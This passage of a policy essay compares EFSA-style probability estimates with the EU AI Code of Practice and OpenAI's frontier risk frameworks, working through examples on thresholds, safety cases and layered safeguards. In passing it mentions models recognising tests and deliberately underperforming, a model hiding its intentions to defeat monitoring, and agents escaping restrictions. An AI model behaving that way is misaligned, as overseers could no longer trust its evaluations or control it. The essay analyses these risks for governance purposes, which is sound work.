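| How they define the question | By naming a study that would settle it | By writing risk scenarios |
| Form of the estimate | A probability or range wherever possible | Numbers, words or a mixture |
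| Remaining uncertainty | Experts list what they left out and what they assumed | Companies explain uncertainties and assumptions, and add a safety margin |
| Who decides what is acceptable | Public officials | The company, which must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office |

The last and largest difference is that, under the Code, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then judges whether its own product meets them. There are some safeguards against bias. For example, the senior manager who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research or products, and outside evaluators may test the model. But if the company writes "unlikely", the AI Office has to guess both how probable the company thinks the harm is and how much risk it was willing to accept. An undefined word therefore leaves more unclear in an AI company's report than in EFSA's advice, because EFSA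 leaves the decision about acceptable risk to an official.

Companies must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. This requirement closely resembles EFSA's conditional conclusions and has the same weakness if nobody says how likely those conditions are.

### Safety margins and precaution

The safety margin allows for some of the uncertainty that EFSA would express as a wide probability range. Companies must allow for improvements to a model after they assess it, tests that understate its abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. They must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, the kind of evidence Cooke's test questions provide. The Code does not specify the size of the margin.

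A safety margin implies a probability of error even if nobody calculates it. In a hypothetical case, a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and restricts any model that scores 50% or more. Better tools have raised earlier models' scores after release by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the gains follow a bell curve, a model that scored just under 50% has about a 16% chance of later passing 60%. The company could report that figure, and the AI Office could then ask whether that chance of error was low enough.

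In the Code's introductory recitals, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for risks they cannot fully assess with the available data. The only practical consequence stated there is that companies should consider current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. The duty not to proceed is a stronger form of precaution. A company that cannot determine that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model before going further.

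The Code comes closest to EFSA's approach in its rule on forecasting capability. Companies must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The outcomes should often be known within a few years, so the AI Office could use them to check each company's calibration. Companies must also report serious incidents, along with any related pattern of near misses. They have two days to report if their model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Over time these reports could supply some of the evidence that estimates of harm now lack.

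Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, also leads the International AI Safety Report, a review that independent experts write for governments. Bengio and colleagues call the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but serious harm may occur while officials wait for strong evidence. The dilemma is less severe for reversible measures.

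The first edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., January 2025) described expert opinion on losing control of AI in words. Some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and others modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. Officials can see from this that experts disagree, which a single average would have hidden, but they can't tell whether "implausible" means 1% or one in a million.

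### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the Code and with a similar Californian law. Druzin and colleagues object that the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction, but OpenAI does assess the risk of losing control of a model. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from such a loss of control, from cyberattacks, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its published risk tiers, however, describe what a model can do and contain no probabilities of harm. A model reaches the highest cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

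There are good reasons to base safeguards on capabilities. Testers can give a model a hacking task today and see whether it succeeds, whereas the probability of harm also depends on who gets access to the model and how well their targets defend themselves. People who disagree strongly about the risk of catastrophe can also agree in advance that a certain ability calls for stronger safeguards.

But the tiers would not easily pass EFSA's word-by-word check, because terms such as "many" systems and "meaningful" help for a novice weapon-maker are imprecise. Two testers could agree on every result and still put a model in different tiers. OpenAI acknowledges that the decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

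When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because staff could not rule it out. This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is less capable. It still requires a judgement about how small the remaining doubt must be. Suppose staff initially give a 20% probability that a model is over the threshold. Their tests flag 90% of models that are over it and 10% of those that are not. If the tests don't flag the model, then:

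P(over the threshold | not flagged) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

If models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, so that the tests flag only half of the models over the threshold, the figure is about 12%. A company might call either result "ruled out", and outsiders would not know which it had accepted.

The rules for models that have crossed a threshold also depend on an unstated probability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy still in use, staff may not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. "Sufficiently minimized" has the same fault as "negligible", because it combines an estimate of how small the risk is with a judgment about how small it needs to be.

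OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a threshold can lead to precaution before the evidence is complete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that this finding and a recent security incident led to a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold.

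Justifying a short pause does not require a precise probability. If pausing loses 1 unit of value and the possible harm is 200 units, the pause is worthwhile whenever it reduces the probability of that harm by more than half a percentage point. OpenAI needed only to judge that its pause would exceed this threshold. But the word "may" does not specify how weak the evidence would have had to be for OpenAI to continue training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would act the same way next time.

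### Safety cases and layers of protection

A company that crosses a threshold has to act, and it also has to show that it has done enough. It can do this with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them both for companies making their own decisions and for regulators checking compliance.

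OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

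A safety case gives reasons that other people can examine, which Narayanan and Kapoor found lacking in forecasts of AI catastrophe. A critic can therefore dispute a particular claim instead of just doubting a number. But the conclusion that a system is "acceptably safe" still depends on how probable the claims are. If the argument needs ten claims to be true and the company is 98% sure of each, the probability that all ten are true is about 82% when the claims are independent, and could be as low as 80% when they are not.

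The company also has to consider what happens if the argument fails. Suppose the risk of a serious accident is 0.1% if all ten claims are true and 5% if any is false. With an 82% probability that they are all true, the formula that Ord and colleagues use gives:

0.82 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 5% ≈ 1%

The total risk is about ten times the figure in the argument. A safety case that included this calculation would be more useful to a regulator than the argument or the probability alone, because the regulator could see which claims mattered most and how much doubt remained.

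OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's current approach. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, staff use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

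OpenAI relies on four layers of protection:

- training the model to behave as its developers intend;
- restricting its access to files, tools and networks;
- blocking dangerous requests and actions;
- monitoring the model so that staff can intervene.

If one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. But several layers add much less safety if one cause can defeat them all. For instance, a model that could hide its intentions might defeat both its training and the monitoring. OpenAI does not expect the first layer to be reliable during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on restricted access and monitoring.

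The risk also depends on how many AI agents are working at once. 日本時事新聞 mentions a research project in which OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each agent independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping its restrictions, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 63%. A probability that sounds tiny for one agent can therefore be far too high for a whole project, and a phrase such as "very unlikely" is too vague to show the difference.

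OpenAI does give a number for one safeguard, saying that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. People can test that claim, and a fast stop should reduce the damage. An official would also need to know how likely the monitors are to notice the problem and how much harm a model could do before anyone gives the order.

### Putting numbers on a specific harm

Some AI harms are common enough to count, but researchers often leave out the probability. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools. Only one of 21 common fairness measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and three-quarters of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

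One standard for hiring treats a result as unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose a tool's ratio averages 0.85 across employers and follows a bell curve. About 16% of employers will get an unfair result if the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 31% will if it is 0.10. An employer who sees only the average cannot tell which of these risks it faces.

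Whether a particular employer's ratio falls below 0.80 is a well-defined question. Researchers can study it with data, and experts can widen their range if the test applications differ from real ones. The question therefore meets EFSA's conditions for a probability, although most published measures do not provide one. Wilson and colleagues explain that the 0.80 threshold comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that there is currently no evidence that it captures unfairness better than 0.70 or 0.90.

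A company could try something similar for cyberattacks. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. After agreeing on what "materially contribute" means, an expert panel could estimate the probability of such an incident in the year after a model's release.

Suppose the experts think that between 20 and 100 capable groups will use the model to attempt an attack of this size, and that each has between a 0.01% and a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is between 0.2% and 39%. That range is too wide for an official whose limit is 1% to tell whether the risk exceeds it. But most of the width comes from uncertainty about each group's chance of success, so the company should concentrate on testing its safeguards. If tests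 showed that this chance was at most 0.02%, the top of the range would fall from 39% to about 2%.

This estimate could meet EFSA's minimum requirements. The question would be well-defined, past attacks would provide some evidence, and the panel would report a range and give its reasons. The company could also check the experts' calibration with test questions, such as how many ransomware attacks organisations reported last year.

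### When nobody can say whether the threshold is crossed

Some precautionary rules fail because they require a probability that nobody can give. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) discusses a proposal to take fairly cheap precautions to protect any AI system whose probability of sentience is above a threshold. A sentient system is one that has conscious experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who supports such an approach, describes the threshold in words, as a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore".

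McClelland objects that scientists disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness and whether the signs they use in animals apply to machines. Any estimate would have a large margin of error. If the threshold were 5% and the estimate ran from 0.1% to 40%, nobody could confidently say whether the precautions were required.

The rule could still work when the range is wide, because people could agree to take precautions whenever the top of the range was above the threshold. OpenAI does much the same when it treats a capability as present because staff cannot rule it out. A more serious problem is that experts also disagree about the range. Some confidently deny that current language models are conscious, while others think the question is open. McClelland argues that this disagreement is a problem for a stricter proposal to avoid building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain,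 because people would first have to agree on which systems those are.

Whether an AI is conscious is not yet a well-defined question by EFSA's standard, because experts have not agreed on an observation that would settle it. McClelland proposes asking a narrower question, whether the AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so scientists can answer "no" without deciding whether sharks are conscious. Similarly, researchers could rule out sentience in an AI that had no states of this kind. If they found such states, they would still not know whether the AI was sentient.
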